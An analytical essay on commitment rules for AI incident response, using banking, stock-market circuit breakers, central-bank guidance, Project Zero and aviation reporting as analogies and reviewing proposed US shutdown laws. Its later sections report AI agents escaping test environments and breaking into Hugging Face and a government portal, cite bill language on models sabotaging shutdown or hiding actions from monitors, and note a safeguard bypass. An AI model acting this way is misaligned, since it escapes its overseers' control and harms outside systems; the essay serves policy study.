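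The figures also leave out part of the benefit. Officials told GAO that banks hold more capital than required so that they stay clear of the trigger, and the 569 don't include banks that survived for this reason. State supervisors found it easier to close a bank despite political pressure when the law required it. The 90-day limit also gave potential buyers time to study a failing bank's books, which officials said led to higher bids. These gains come from predictability, so they depend on people expecting supervisors to follow the rule, but some officials and an industry group thought large banks were more likely than small ones to get help or extra time.

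A capital trigger in banking works much like a harm trigger in AI. A state that acts only after the deaths, injuries or enormous damage that most of SB 53's definitions require is like a supervisor who acts only after a bank's capital has run out. The weakness in the banking rule persisted after the 2008 crisis. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised shortly before a run by its depositors destroyed it in March 2023.

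### Stock markets that close when prices fall

A *circuit breaker* stops trading on an exchange when prices move by a set amount. American exchanges adopted them after the crash of October 1987 to give traders time to find out what was happening and raise cash. Under the present rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. If it falls 20%, trading ends for the day.

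China introduced its own circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. According to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, a 5% move in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended it for the day. The index reached both limits on the first day. CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016) puts the first halt at about 13:13. When trading resumed, prices plunged again and the market closed early.

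On 7 January the exchanges closed sooner, less than half an hour after they opened, including the 15-minute pause. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening, after four days of trading. Its spokesman, quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), denied that the mechanism was the main cause of the slump but said that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect".

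Critics blamed the *magnet effect*, in which traders who fear a halt is near rush to sell, and their selling triggers it. Suppose a fund has to raise cash by this evening and the market is down 6%. Selling everything now instead of gradually over the afternoon costs the fund 1% in worse prices. If the market closes before the fund has sold, it loses 5%. The fund should sell at once if it thinks the chance of a closure is above 20%, and each fund that sells raises that chance for the others. If the halt lasts only 15 minutes and costs the fund 0.5%, the fund does better to wait even when a halt is certain.

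On this reasoning, the dangerous part of the Chinese rule was its second step. Once prices had fallen by 5%, a further fall of two percentage points would leave investors unable to trade until the next day. Analysts quoted by Fortune similarly complained that the levels were too low and too close together. In the United States, the first two steps are six points apart, and both halt trading only briefly.

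The evidence for a magnet effect is mixed. The second fall on both Chinese days was fast, as a magnet effect would predict, but ordinary panic could also explain the speed. Economists who later examined intraday Chinese prices found no magnet effect. Share prices also fell further after the regulator removed the circuit breaker. *China reverses course on circuit-breaker mechanism, highlighting continued financial policy uncertainty* (Jackson, 2016) reports a gain of about 2% on 8 January, the first day without it, but the Shanghai index went on to lose more than a fifth of its value over the month.

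The American evidence on trading halts is mixed. In October 1997, the New York Stock Exchange's triggers were still fixed point falls in the Dow Jones index. On 27 October, the exchange halted trading for half an hour after the index fell 350 points. When trading resumed, the index took only about 25 minutes to reach the next trigger, a fall of 550 points, which ended the day's trading. Michael Goldstein and Kenneth Kavajecz studied the orders from that day and found signs that traders had hurried to trade before the market closed.

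In March 2020, the S&P 500 reached the 7% trigger on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. Trading resumed after 15 minutes each time. The index ended those days down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2%, and it never reached the 13% trigger. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and found no significant magnet effect. The exchanges in the group were judging their own rule, and four halts in eight trading days are a small sample. Still, the contrast with China supports the view that the length of a halt and the distance to the next trigger matter more than whether a trigger exists.

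Both countries loosened their rules after a painful halt. American exchanges widened their triggers through a public rule change about six months after the 1997 closure and kept the mechanism, while the Chinese regulator abandoned its rule overnight. The regulator may well have been right to do so, since a rule that frightens people into selling is worse than none. But Chinese shares had often swung by 5% or more in the summer of 2015, so the regulator could have foreseen that its trigger would soon be reached, and traders had little reason to rely on its next rule.

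An AI company could also create a magnet effect. If customers know that one more incident this week will shut the agent down for a month, some will run a month's payroll through it tonight, while it is known to be faulty. A short first suspension gives them much less reason to hurry.

### Unemployment thresholds

In August 2013 the Bank of England promised to keep its interest rate at 0.5% at least until unemployment fell to 7%. It hoped that firms and households would borrow and spend more freely if they did not fear an early rise. In *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013), the Bank's rate-setting committee called 7% "a 'threshold', not a 'trigger'". Once unemployment fell that far, the committee would reconsider the rate but would not necessarily raise it.

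The promise had three escape clauses, which the Bank called knockouts. It would lapse if the rate-setting committee thought inflation 18 to 24 months ahead was more likely than not to be 2.5% or higher, if medium-term inflation expectations were no longer well anchored, or if low rates seriously threatened financial stability in a way that regulators could not contain. A separate Bank committee would judge the threat to financial stability and publish its view. The rate-setting committee itself would judge the two inflation conditions, so outsiders could not verify whether those had been met.

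Unemployment was then 7.8%. People took the guidance to mean about three years of unchanged rates, as City AM's headline *Bank of England rates unlikely to increase until second half of 2016* indicates. By January 2014 the official figure was 7.1%. In February the Bank replaced the threshold with broader guidance, based on how much spare capacity it thought the economy had, and said that rate rises, when they came, would be gradual.

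The Bank had kept its promise exactly. It did not raise the rate above 0.5% until August 2018, so a family that had borrowed in 2013 expecting three years of low rates got them. However, its unemployment forecast had been badly wrong. Employers were hiring quickly while output per worker stagnated, so unemployment of 7% was no longer the signal the committee had expected. The Bank had warned in August 2013 that it was very unsure about future productivity. It chose unemployment partly because the figure is widely understood and seldom revised. Those qualities made the threshold easy to check, but not a good measure of the economy's strength.

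The US Federal Reserve had gone first, saying in December 2012 that it would keep its rate near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5%, provided that it expected inflation of no more than 2.5% one to two years ahead and longer-term inflation expectations remained stable. Unemployment fell faster than forecast, and in December 2013 the Fed added that it would probably keep the rate there until "well past the time" when unemployment fell below 6.5%. It dropped the threshold in March 2014, with unemployment at 6.7%, and first raised the rate in December 2015, when unemployment was 5.0%.

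Each central bank had promised only what it would not do before its threshold was reached, not what it would do then. Once the threshold was close, people could learn almost nothing from the promise about the following year. Many had also understood the promise to be firmer than it was. The UK's official budget forecaster, the OBR, wrote in *Forward guidance by the Monetary Policy Committee* (2013) that the Bank "will not consider raising" its rate before unemployment reached 7%, whereas the Bank had stated this as an intention. In June 2014, after further shifts in the Bank's signals about when rates would rise, a member of Parliament compared the Bank to an unreliable boyfriend.

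AI developers make the same kind of promise when they say that a model will stay offline "at least until" it passes a test. A hospital that depends on the model needs to know what happens after it passes. If the company would still need a week to decide, it should tell the hospital so at the start, because otherwise the hospital will expect the model back as soon as it passes.

### A deadline for fixing software

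Project Zero is a team at Google that looks for security flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. Since 2014 it has given each vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. According to Google Project Zero (2019, last updated July 2025), its researchers had previously let vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade, but many fixes took over six months and some flaws were never fixed.

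Google (2015) reported that vendors had fixed 85% of 154 flaws within 90 days, and 95% of the 73 most recent. By July 2025, its team had counted 2,131 flaws subject to the deadline and had published 95 of them without a fix, a success rate of 95.5%.

That rate slightly overstates how well the 90-day limit worked. In February 2015 the team added a 14-day grace period for vendors that had already scheduled a fix. The change followed criticism of the team for publishing flaws in Apple's and Microsoft's products, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015). Of the 1,927 flaws since then, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days, or about 85%. They fixed another 238, about one in eight of all fixes, during the grace period and missed the deadline for 60. Some of the vendors that used the grace period surely needed it, but others had probably learned to treat day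 104 as the deadline.

Nobody ran a comparison group without deadlines, and the team is assessing its own policy. It cites one vendor that became 40% faster over seven years and another that doubled the frequency of its security updates, but the whole industry was improving over that period. Still, the contrast with the earlier decade is large enough to suggest that the deadline caused much of the improvement.

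The team has changed its rule often, and has usually announced the change and the reason together.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| February 2015 | Up to 14 extra days if the vendor has scheduled a fix |
| January 2020 | Details published on day 90 even if the fix comes earlier |
| April 2021 | Details published 30 days after a fix, if the vendor meets the deadline |
| July 2025 | Public notice, within about a week, that a vendor has received a report |
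| November 2026 | Details published on day 90 whether or not a fix exists; no grace period |
| February 2027 | Limit falls to 60 days |
| January 2028 | Limit falls to 30 days |

Willis (2021) presented the 30-day delay as part of a yearly review that included comments from the vendors who receive most of the reports. The July 2025 change addressed a different group, phone makers, who often wait for a chip company's fix before they can update their own products and might not know that one is due. Under the trial announced in Willis (2025), the team names the vendor, the product and the deadline's expiry date, but withholds the technical details. An AI developer could similarly announce right after an incident that a deadline had started, which would let customers prepare and make a missed deadline obvious.

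*Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) explains the latest version of the policy. AI has made it much faster to find flaws and to work out an attack from a published fix, so secrecy protects users for less time. The team also finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate with vendors over each one. Those negotiations were often about whether a flaw counted as fixed, which has no effect on publication under the new policy. The trigger is now a set number of days after the date of the report, which a computer can apply and nobody can dispute.

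Vendors raised two objections that apply to any strict deadline. They might fix flaws with a deadline before more dangerous flaws without one, and Project Zero had already heard of this happening. A vendor that could not meet a 30-day limit might also stop trying. Project Zero responded by lowering the limit in stages. It gave vendors 81 days' notice of the first reduction and more than a year's notice of the second, much longer than AI companies have usually given before changing their safety frameworks.

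Exceptions have been rare and public. By July 2025, Google had extended the deadline for ten of 2,103 reports, and it lists each one with the number of days. The ten came from five episodes. The longest extension, to 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor design flaws that software updates could not easily fix. Anyone can see from the list what it takes to get an exception, and a vendor with an ordinary flaw knows not to expect one.

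Project Zero has the best record of the four, but its rule was also the easiest to keep. When a vendor misses the deadline, the team only has to publish a report it has already written, while the vendor is embarrassed and its users bear the risk. An AI company that promises to shut down its own product has to harm itself to keep the promise. The closest AI equivalent to Project Zero would be an outside evaluator who announced that she would publish every serious finding after 90 days, but the contracts under which evaluators now work inside the companies would not always allow this.

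### Commitment and cheap talk in the laboratory

In all these cases other things changed along with the rule. Experiments avoid that problem by randomly assigning people to different rules. In *Central bank reputation, cheap talk and transparency as substitutes for commitment*, Duffy and Heinemann (2021) had students play Barro and Gordon's inflation game for money. The main experiment had 480 participants in Berlin and Pittsburgh, and another 56 in Irvine played a version with committees.

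In the main experiment, participants played in groups of five, with one setting policy and four forecasting inflation. The instructions described inflation and unemployment as water in two containers, so that participants' opinions about central banks wouldn't affect their play. Forecasters earned more the closer their forecasts were. The policymaker earned most when inflation was 40 and unemployment was 120, but unemployment averaged 140 unless inflation exceeded the forecasts, so she had a reason to surprise the forecasters. After each round, the game continued with a probability of five in six. In theory, that was enough for the policymaker's concern about her reputation to hold inflation at 40, compared with 80 if she had no such concern.

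| Version of the game | Average inflation |
|---|---|
| Commitment: forecasters see the policymaker's decision before they forecast | 45 |
| Committee of three sets policy after the forecasts | 67 |
| Cheap talk: policymaker announces a plan but may depart from it | 69 |
| Economic transparency: forecasters learn of shocks in advance | 75 |
| Discretion: policymaker decides after the forecasts | 75 |
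| Cheap talk, and forecasters later see what the policymaker did | 78 |
| Policy transparency: no announcement, but forecasters later see what the policymaker did | 79 |

Only commitment brought inflation close to the target. Reputation had little effect, although in theory it could have been enough on its own. The differences in average policy among the other six versions were not statistically significant.

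The forecasts directly measure how much people trusted the policymaker. When her decision was binding, forecasters raised their forecasts by 0.94 for each extra unit she chose. When she only announced a plan, they raised them by 0.41 for each extra unit announced, a little less than half as much. When they could check afterwards whether she had kept her word, the figure fell to 0.21. Transparency reduced trust in the promises it was supposed to support, probably because it showed people how often policymakers broke them.

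Nonbinding announcements benefited the policymakers for a time. Forecasters who partly believed the announcements expected too little inflation, and the unexpected inflation lowered unemployment. The policymakers' earnings were not reliably lower than under commitment, but the advantage shrank as the players gained experience. A company that publishes a rule it does not intend to keep could likewise benefit until customers have seen a few incidents.

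Unemployment varied less under commitment than under discretion, with a standard deviation of 16.6 against 19.5, although Duffy and Heinemann had expected commitment to produce larger swings when shocks hit. Policymakers with discretion responded too weakly to shocks, and each new policymaker brought a different strategy. The committees, whose members stayed in office throughout, had the smallest swings, at 14.7. This is some support for giving incident decisions to a standing group that has practised together, though the committees still produced far more inflation than commitment did.

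The commitment in this experiment was stronger than any published rule could be. The policymaker saw the round's shock and made her decision, and forecasters then saw the decision itself. The result therefore shows the value of a fully credible promise, but not how close a written rule backed by a fine or a bond would come to it. The players were students, and most policymakers held the role only until the current game ended, so they had little time to earn a reputation.

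Reputation worked better in earlier experiments. Duffy and Heinemann describe a 2001 experiment by Van Huyck and colleagues in which a "dictator" taxed a "peasant's" harvest of beans. Reputation was an imperfect substitute for commitment, and it worked better when the peasant earned more from investing. Without any commitment, about three-quarters of the groups in a 2003 experiment by Arifovic and Sargent came close to the best outcome, although some later slid back. The policymaker in that experiment had to decide without seeing the forecasts, so it could not surprise people on purpose. An AI company knows during an incident which contracts its customers have signed, so its position is closer to the policymaker's in the later experiment.

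### Independent central banks

Governments that hand control of interest rates to an independent central bank make a looser kind of commitment. In a well-known comparison from 1993, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers ranked 16 rich countries by the independence of their central banks. From 1955 to 1988, inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, compared with 7.6% in New Zealand and 8.5% in Spain, which had the least independent. Growth and unemployment showed no clear relation to independence, so keeping inflation low did not seem to require slower growth or higher unemployment.

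Critics doubted that central bank independence caused low inflation. Adam Posen argued that countries with a strong financial industry opposed to inflation tend to get both. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron compared about 60 countries in 1997 and found that independence explained little about inflation after controlling for factors such as openness to trade and past inflation. In developing countries, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti found in 1992 that inflation was related to how often governments replaced the head of the central bank, but not to the independence written into law. By the same reasoning, a reader of an AI company's policy might pay more attention to how long heads of safety last in the job than to the powers they have.

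Posen also tested whether independence makes people trust a central bank. If it does, an independent bank should be able to lower inflation with less unemployment. He found that lowering inflation caused no less unemployment in countries with independent banks. Independence may therefore have worked by putting stricter people in charge, without making the public believe them any sooner. Similarly, a strict head of safety at an AI developer would still limit the harm, but she might not win over suspicious customers until she had a track record.

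### Surveys about AI companies

Surveys confirm that AI companies start with little trust. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults in August 2024, 59% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Among about 1,000 AI experts, the figure was 55%. Among the public, 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively.

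A larger survey, by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Fewer than half were willing to trust AI systems, but 83% said they would be more willing if safeguards such as human oversight and independent checks were in place. This supports publishing a response rule, but only weakly. It is easy to tell an interviewer that one likes safeguards, and a question about safeguards in general does not distinguish a promise to act within four hours from a promise to take safety seriously. Both surveys also predate the incidents of 2026.

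Customers' contracts would be better evidence of trust than their stated opinions. If publishing a response rule raises trust in a developer, hospitals and banks should then give its agents more important work. A developer could test this by offering the four-hour rule, with a penalty for breaking it, to a random half of its new customers and comparing the work each half gives its agents. It could offer a third group the same rule without the penalty, to learn whether customers discount promises that carry no penalty as heavily as the students did.

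## When regulators should bind their own emergency powers

A hospital that trusts its developer's four-hour rule still has to guess what the government will do. An agency might order the agent shut down within an hour, or let it run long after the company's deadline. Officials earn nothing from each day the agent runs, which makes them easier to trust than executives in one respect. But their promises can be time-inconsistent too. They may threaten to stop a model and then find that too many people depend on it to do so, or promise developers freedom and then overreact to a frightening event. They may also promise leniency to companies that report incidents, then punish them once the reports arrive.

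### Too widely used to stop

*Forbearance* is a regulator's choice not to act even though the conditions for acting are met. In banking, prompt corrective action was meant to prevent this failing, which can arise even if every official is honest and competent.

Suppose 100 hospitals use the same model for bookings and triage, and everyone expects a serious fault at some point. Leaving the faulty model on until the developer repairs it would do $50 million of harm to patients. Suspending it would cost $1 million for each hospital without a backup and $100,000 for each hospital with one. A backup costs $200,000.

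If no hospital has a backup, suspending the model costs $100 million, so an agency that wants to minimize total harm leaves it running. If every hospital has one, suspension costs $10 million and the agency goes ahead. It switches to suspension once at least 56 hospitals have backups. A backup costs $200,000 and saves a hospital $900,000 during a suspension, so hospitals buy backups only if they expect the agency to suspend the model. Either expectation can therefore lead the agency to do what the hospitals expected. The total cost, including backups, is $30 million if they expect a suspension and $50 million if they don't.

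A law requiring the agency to suspend the model would help only if hospitals believed the agency would do it. If they didn't, the agency would have to cause $100 million of damage to keep its word. It is safer to require hospitals to keep backups, much as a government might ban building on a flood plain, because the agency will then want to suspend the model as threatened.

The US government has had trouble giving up Anthropic's models. It designated the company a "supply chain risk" after Anthropic refused to amend its Pentagon contract to allow "all lawful use" of its technology. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes one group of officials phasing out the models over six months while another worked to give more agencies access to them. The dispute was about contract terms, not safety, but officials who wanted to withdraw a dangerous model would probably meet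 the same resistance from colleagues who were using it.

### The order of June 2026

An official who leaves a model running will get the blame for any attack that follows. If she stops it needlessly, millions of users each lose a little, and few will know who made the decision. She therefore has reason to overreact to an alarming report.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to find security flaws and show how to exploit them. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports. The department lifted the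 controls later that month.

The order surprised people because the administration had promised the opposite. Just Security contrasts it with the government's "hands off" approach to AI model exports and with an executive order from earlier that month that praised removing bureaucratic constraints. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* argues that the administration's written policy and officials' statements gave Anthropic good reason to think it could release Fable without explicit approval.

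Whether the order was an overreaction depends on how serious the flaw was, and people disagreed about that. Officials had also learned something new, so changing course was not necessarily time-inconsistent. Even if the order was justified, LawAI (the Institute for Law & AI) criticizes the government for improvising with legal powers not designed for frontier AI, apparently because it was caught by surprise, and for denying the company due process. The policy analysts Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, quoted in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*, warned that unexplained orders "will make companies slow-walk new models". If they are right, the expectation of such orders delays new models even in years when the government issues none.

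### The shutdown proposals

Several politicians, and Anthropic itself, have since proposed a purpose-built power. None of the proposals had become law by early December 2026.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives on 23 July, days after the news that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from systems whose training would cost more than $100 million in computing power, and would require them to keep the technical ability to shut those systems down. That requirement is useful whether officials follow a rule or use discretion, because an order to shut a system down works only if the company can carry it out.

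The bill also lets the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to act after certain incidents outside structured testing. These include a system sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor, or behaving in a way nobody intended and causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The list ends with loss of control, which includes any case where a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Lawyers could argue for weeks about whether the Friday-night agent did that when it opened the payroll database, so the list leaves more to judgement than it first appears to.

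The exemption for testing also makes it unclear whether the bill would cover the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI was evaluating the models when it happened. The bill defines red-teaming, its main example of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. An agency could argue that the exemption ended when the models got out of that environment.

The Secretary's order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and must obey in the meantime. The request fails if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. The company can also go to a federal appeals court. Disobeying an order costs up to $20 million a day. The bill sets no expiration date for orders.

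The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the same month, puts stricter limits on how officials use the power. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Such a risk is one of 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A provisional order lapses after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding. Each order must state what would end it, and at a hearing the Secretary must justify the order.

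Anthropic's own draft bill, a confidential text that Politico published on 16 October, would make the power harder to use. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the draft requires an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model beyond human control. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and that no other agency or official could suspend one. The draft would also override some state AI laws, but Anthropic later told lawmakers that this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

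In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that included an AI kill switch. On 18 September 2026, amid public alarm about AI agents escaping their test environments, he asked state agencies how to require one (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules*). Their recommendations came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), describes an authority to order an immediate shutdown "in an emergency" but does not define "emergency". Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) summarises the authority as a power over systems that officials "deem dangerous".

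A day later, three members of Congress from both parties published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes a "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the wording. Since at least September, senators had been negotiating a power to block unsafe models, with a right to challenge the decision in court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that they had not settled how far the power would reach.

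| Proposal | Condition for acting | Who decides | Limits on the order | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A listed incident has happened | Secretary of Homeland Security | Must be proportionate; court review; no expiry | Introduced in July |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Secretary of Commerce | Written finding; expires after 45 or 90 days; court review | Introduced in July |
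| Anthropic's draft | Similar figures, with three permitted causes | Federal court, at Commerce's request | Commerce must prove its case first | Draft under revision |
| California's recommendations | "An emergency" | State officials | Not yet drafted | Recommendations |
| SAFE AI Act | "A serious and immediate danger" | Federal officials | Sponsors promise due process | Outline |

The California and SAFE AI proposals leave the government the most discretion, though their sponsors may still add definitions. Anthropic's draft leaves the least. All five proposals allow the government to act but don't require it to. If a model met every condition in the FRONTIER Act, its outside evaluator would have to refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary could then choose not to act. The thresholds therefore guard against overreaction but not against inaction. A bank supervisor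 under prompt corrective action has much less choice.

### A number or a judgement

A casualty figure leaves less to an official's judgment than the word "emergency" does when it refers to deaths that people can count, as the AI Kill Switch Act's figure of 10 does. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft refer to 50 casualties that have not happened yet, so an official or a judge has to forecast them.

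The figure sets how large the harm must be, but not how likely. Suppose one model will almost certainly injure 40 people, and another has a one in a hundred chance of injuring 1,000. The first would injure four times as many people on average, yet only the second could meet the threshold. Whether a 1% chance is enough depends on words such as "foreseeable", "material" and "imminent", which need as much interpretation as "emergency". The FRONTIER Act also counts each incident separately, so a model that injured five people in each of twenty incidents would never qualify.

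The 50-person threshold still limits what officials can do. An official who dislikes a company has to explain how its model could hurt more than 50 people, and a judge can test that explanation. Officials don't have to explain this if they only need to declare an "emergency". EFF, a digital-rights group, regards the "supply chain risk" label as retaliation for Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans. A court suspended the sanctions, which EFF thinks would otherwise have cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars. The Cato Institute concludes more broadly from the June order that the people shaping AI policy face "few effective constraints".

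The best case for an open standard is the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke out of their test environments and attacked other companies' systems without killing anyone. An official who had to wait for 10 deaths could not have acted, and one who had to forecast 50 would have found the forecast hard to justify. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that under the FRONTIER Act an escape may have to be reported, while the emergency power begins only at the catastrophic level. A power that covered "serious and immediate danger" could be used for incidents between those two levels.

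Anthropic's draft sets a high threshold and also adds delay. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the outside evaluators. Even a fast court needs time to hear a technical case, and a cyberattack can be over in an afternoon. The court would also have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that nothing tells the court to weigh the harm of not blocking it. A judge could hardly ignore that harm, since it is the reason for the hearing, but the instruction still biases the decision against blocking the model.

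Anthropic had recently received a sudden order, so its wish for a judge is understandable. It would also benefit if officials could seldom use the power. Either motive would lead to much the same draft. A better objection is that the draft never lets the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, yet it overrides state laws that could set such standards. If the thresholds were wrong, only Congress could correct them.

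A regulator's promise not to use one emergency power is worth little if a similar power remains unrestricted. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the bypass that Amazon's researchers found would probably not have justified the June order, because nobody had died and the model had not escaped anyone's control. The FRONTIER Act would have required a written finding of imminent catastrophe, but it is the exclusive route only for restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might still have used export controls and given another reason.

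The same difficulty arises between governments. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors want to let states adopt stronger rules, and California may soon have its own power to shut down a model. If five authorities have this power, and each independently has a 5% chance of using it by mistake in a given year, the chance of at least one needless shutdown is about 23%. But if each independently has a 50% chance of ignoring a real danger, the chance that all five ignore it is only about 3%. Giving the power to several authorities therefore makes it more likely that someone will act on a real danger, but also more likely that someone will shut down a model needlessly. People's views on overriding state law tend to depend on which error they fear more.

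### Reporting to NASA instead of the regulator

The third kind of broken promise concerns incident reports. Before an incident, a regulator does best to promise leniency to anyone who reports it. Once she has the report, she also has the evidence she needs for a fine, and the public may want one. Companies that expect her to break the promise will report as little as the law allows.

American aviation found a way around the problem after a crash. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a ridge on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same ridge. The crew told United, which warned its pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

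The US Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme in 1975 that promised limited immunity, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which had expertise in aviation but no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot, mechanic or air traffic controller who makes or sees a mistake sends NASA a report. Analysts read it and may phone the reporter with questions. If they find an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA and others without saying who reported it. They then date-stamp the part of the form with the reporter's name, return it to the reporter, and keep no copy. The rest of the report, now anonymous, can go into a public database.

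The FAA's regulations forbid it to use these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation another way, such as from radar, it still will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and was the pilot's first in five years. The pilot must also have sent the report within ten days, which the stamped slip proves.

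The promise works as a commitment because the FAA never sees the reporter's name, so it has no temptation to resist. NASA receives around 100,000 reports a year and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. Nobody can tell how many crashes the system has prevented, since flying became safer for many other reasons over the same decades. But the promise was meant to get people to send reports that could embarrass them, and they keep sending them.

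An AI version of aviation's confidential incident reporting would protect engineers better than companies. Thousands of pilots fly the same routes, but only a few developers have frontier models, so a description of an incident may identify the company even without its name. Companies would need a legal promise instead of anonymity. Regulators could adopt the FAA's conditions and promise not to fine a company for an inadvertent violation if it reports the violation within ten days, nobody was hurt, and it has a clean recent record.

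The AI Kill Switch Act falls well short of this. The same department would receive incident reports, order shutdowns and impose fines. Voluntary disclosure is only one of six factors in the size of a fine, so a company cannot know beforehand how much disclosing a violation would reduce its fine. The bill does forgive trivial violations that a company corrects within 30 days.

Neither more reports nor fewer would prove that models are safer. *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that a developer under pressure to report every escape might end up with a model that tries to escape only when nobody is watching. A lenient authority would at least give the developer less reason to ignore escape attempts.

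### What to promise, and what to leave open

A regulator should bind itself to act when many people are coming to depend on a system, the harm builds up slowly, and outsiders can check the trigger. Under these conditions, regulators are most tempted to hold off, and doing so causes the most damage. The promised action can be milder than a shutdown. If an agent used by hospitals exceeds its permissions, the agency could be required to stop the developer from signing up new hospitals, starting the next day. This would keep dependence from growing without disrupting existing customers. If the fault remains after a month, the agency would have to suspend the system or publish its reasons for not doing so. Hospitals would have had time to arrange backups by then, making the threat of suspension more credible.

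A regulator should bind itself not to act when it needs information, such as incident reports, that it could later use against the people who provide it. It should do the same when officials could use an emergency power to win an unrelated dispute, such as one over a contract. The first promise is safest if a separate body holds the information. The second needs a court to enforce it and has to cover every power that could serve the same purpose. Neither promise should stop the regulator from shutting down a system that is dangerous now, so a company that reports its own fault should avoid a fine but could still have its system shut down.

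Officials need discretion over events that nobody thought to list and that could do irreversible harm within hours, because a rule written in advance will probably describe the wrong event. But they need it only briefly. Suppose a shutdown costs the public $5 million a day and would prevent a $1 billion catastrophe if the danger is real. A 45-day order costs $225 million, so it is worth issuing only if the chance of catastrophe is above 22.5%. A five-day order costs $25 million, which lowers the threshold to 2.5%, as long as officials can find out within five days whether the danger is real and renew the order if it is. The FRONTIER Act allows a provisional order to last up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement. When officials have only an afternoon's evidence, a five-day limit would be better, with a judge's approval required for any extension.

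## A response rule tested on OpenAI's 2026 incidents

In May and June 2026, only OpenAI's staff knew that its AI agents were getting out of their test environment, so no official could have used an emergency power. The company has since published enough detail to work out, date by date, what a response rule would have changed.

### From the first escape to the break-in

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability, and it believed the test environment was closed off from the internet. The models got out and searched Hugging Face's systems for the answers to the test. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. The other model involved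 was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells in a version with more safeguards.

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI traced the trouble to the spring. The table below also includes a separate break-in at an Australian government website, with the local date from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
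| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | A team saw some of it, and the work continued |
| 19 June | Broke into an Australian government portal | Did not notice |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of an internal service | Traced an alert to the hacking test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the same service until it failed | Found the takeover, repaired the service and restarted the tests |
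| 8 July | Reached the internet again | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
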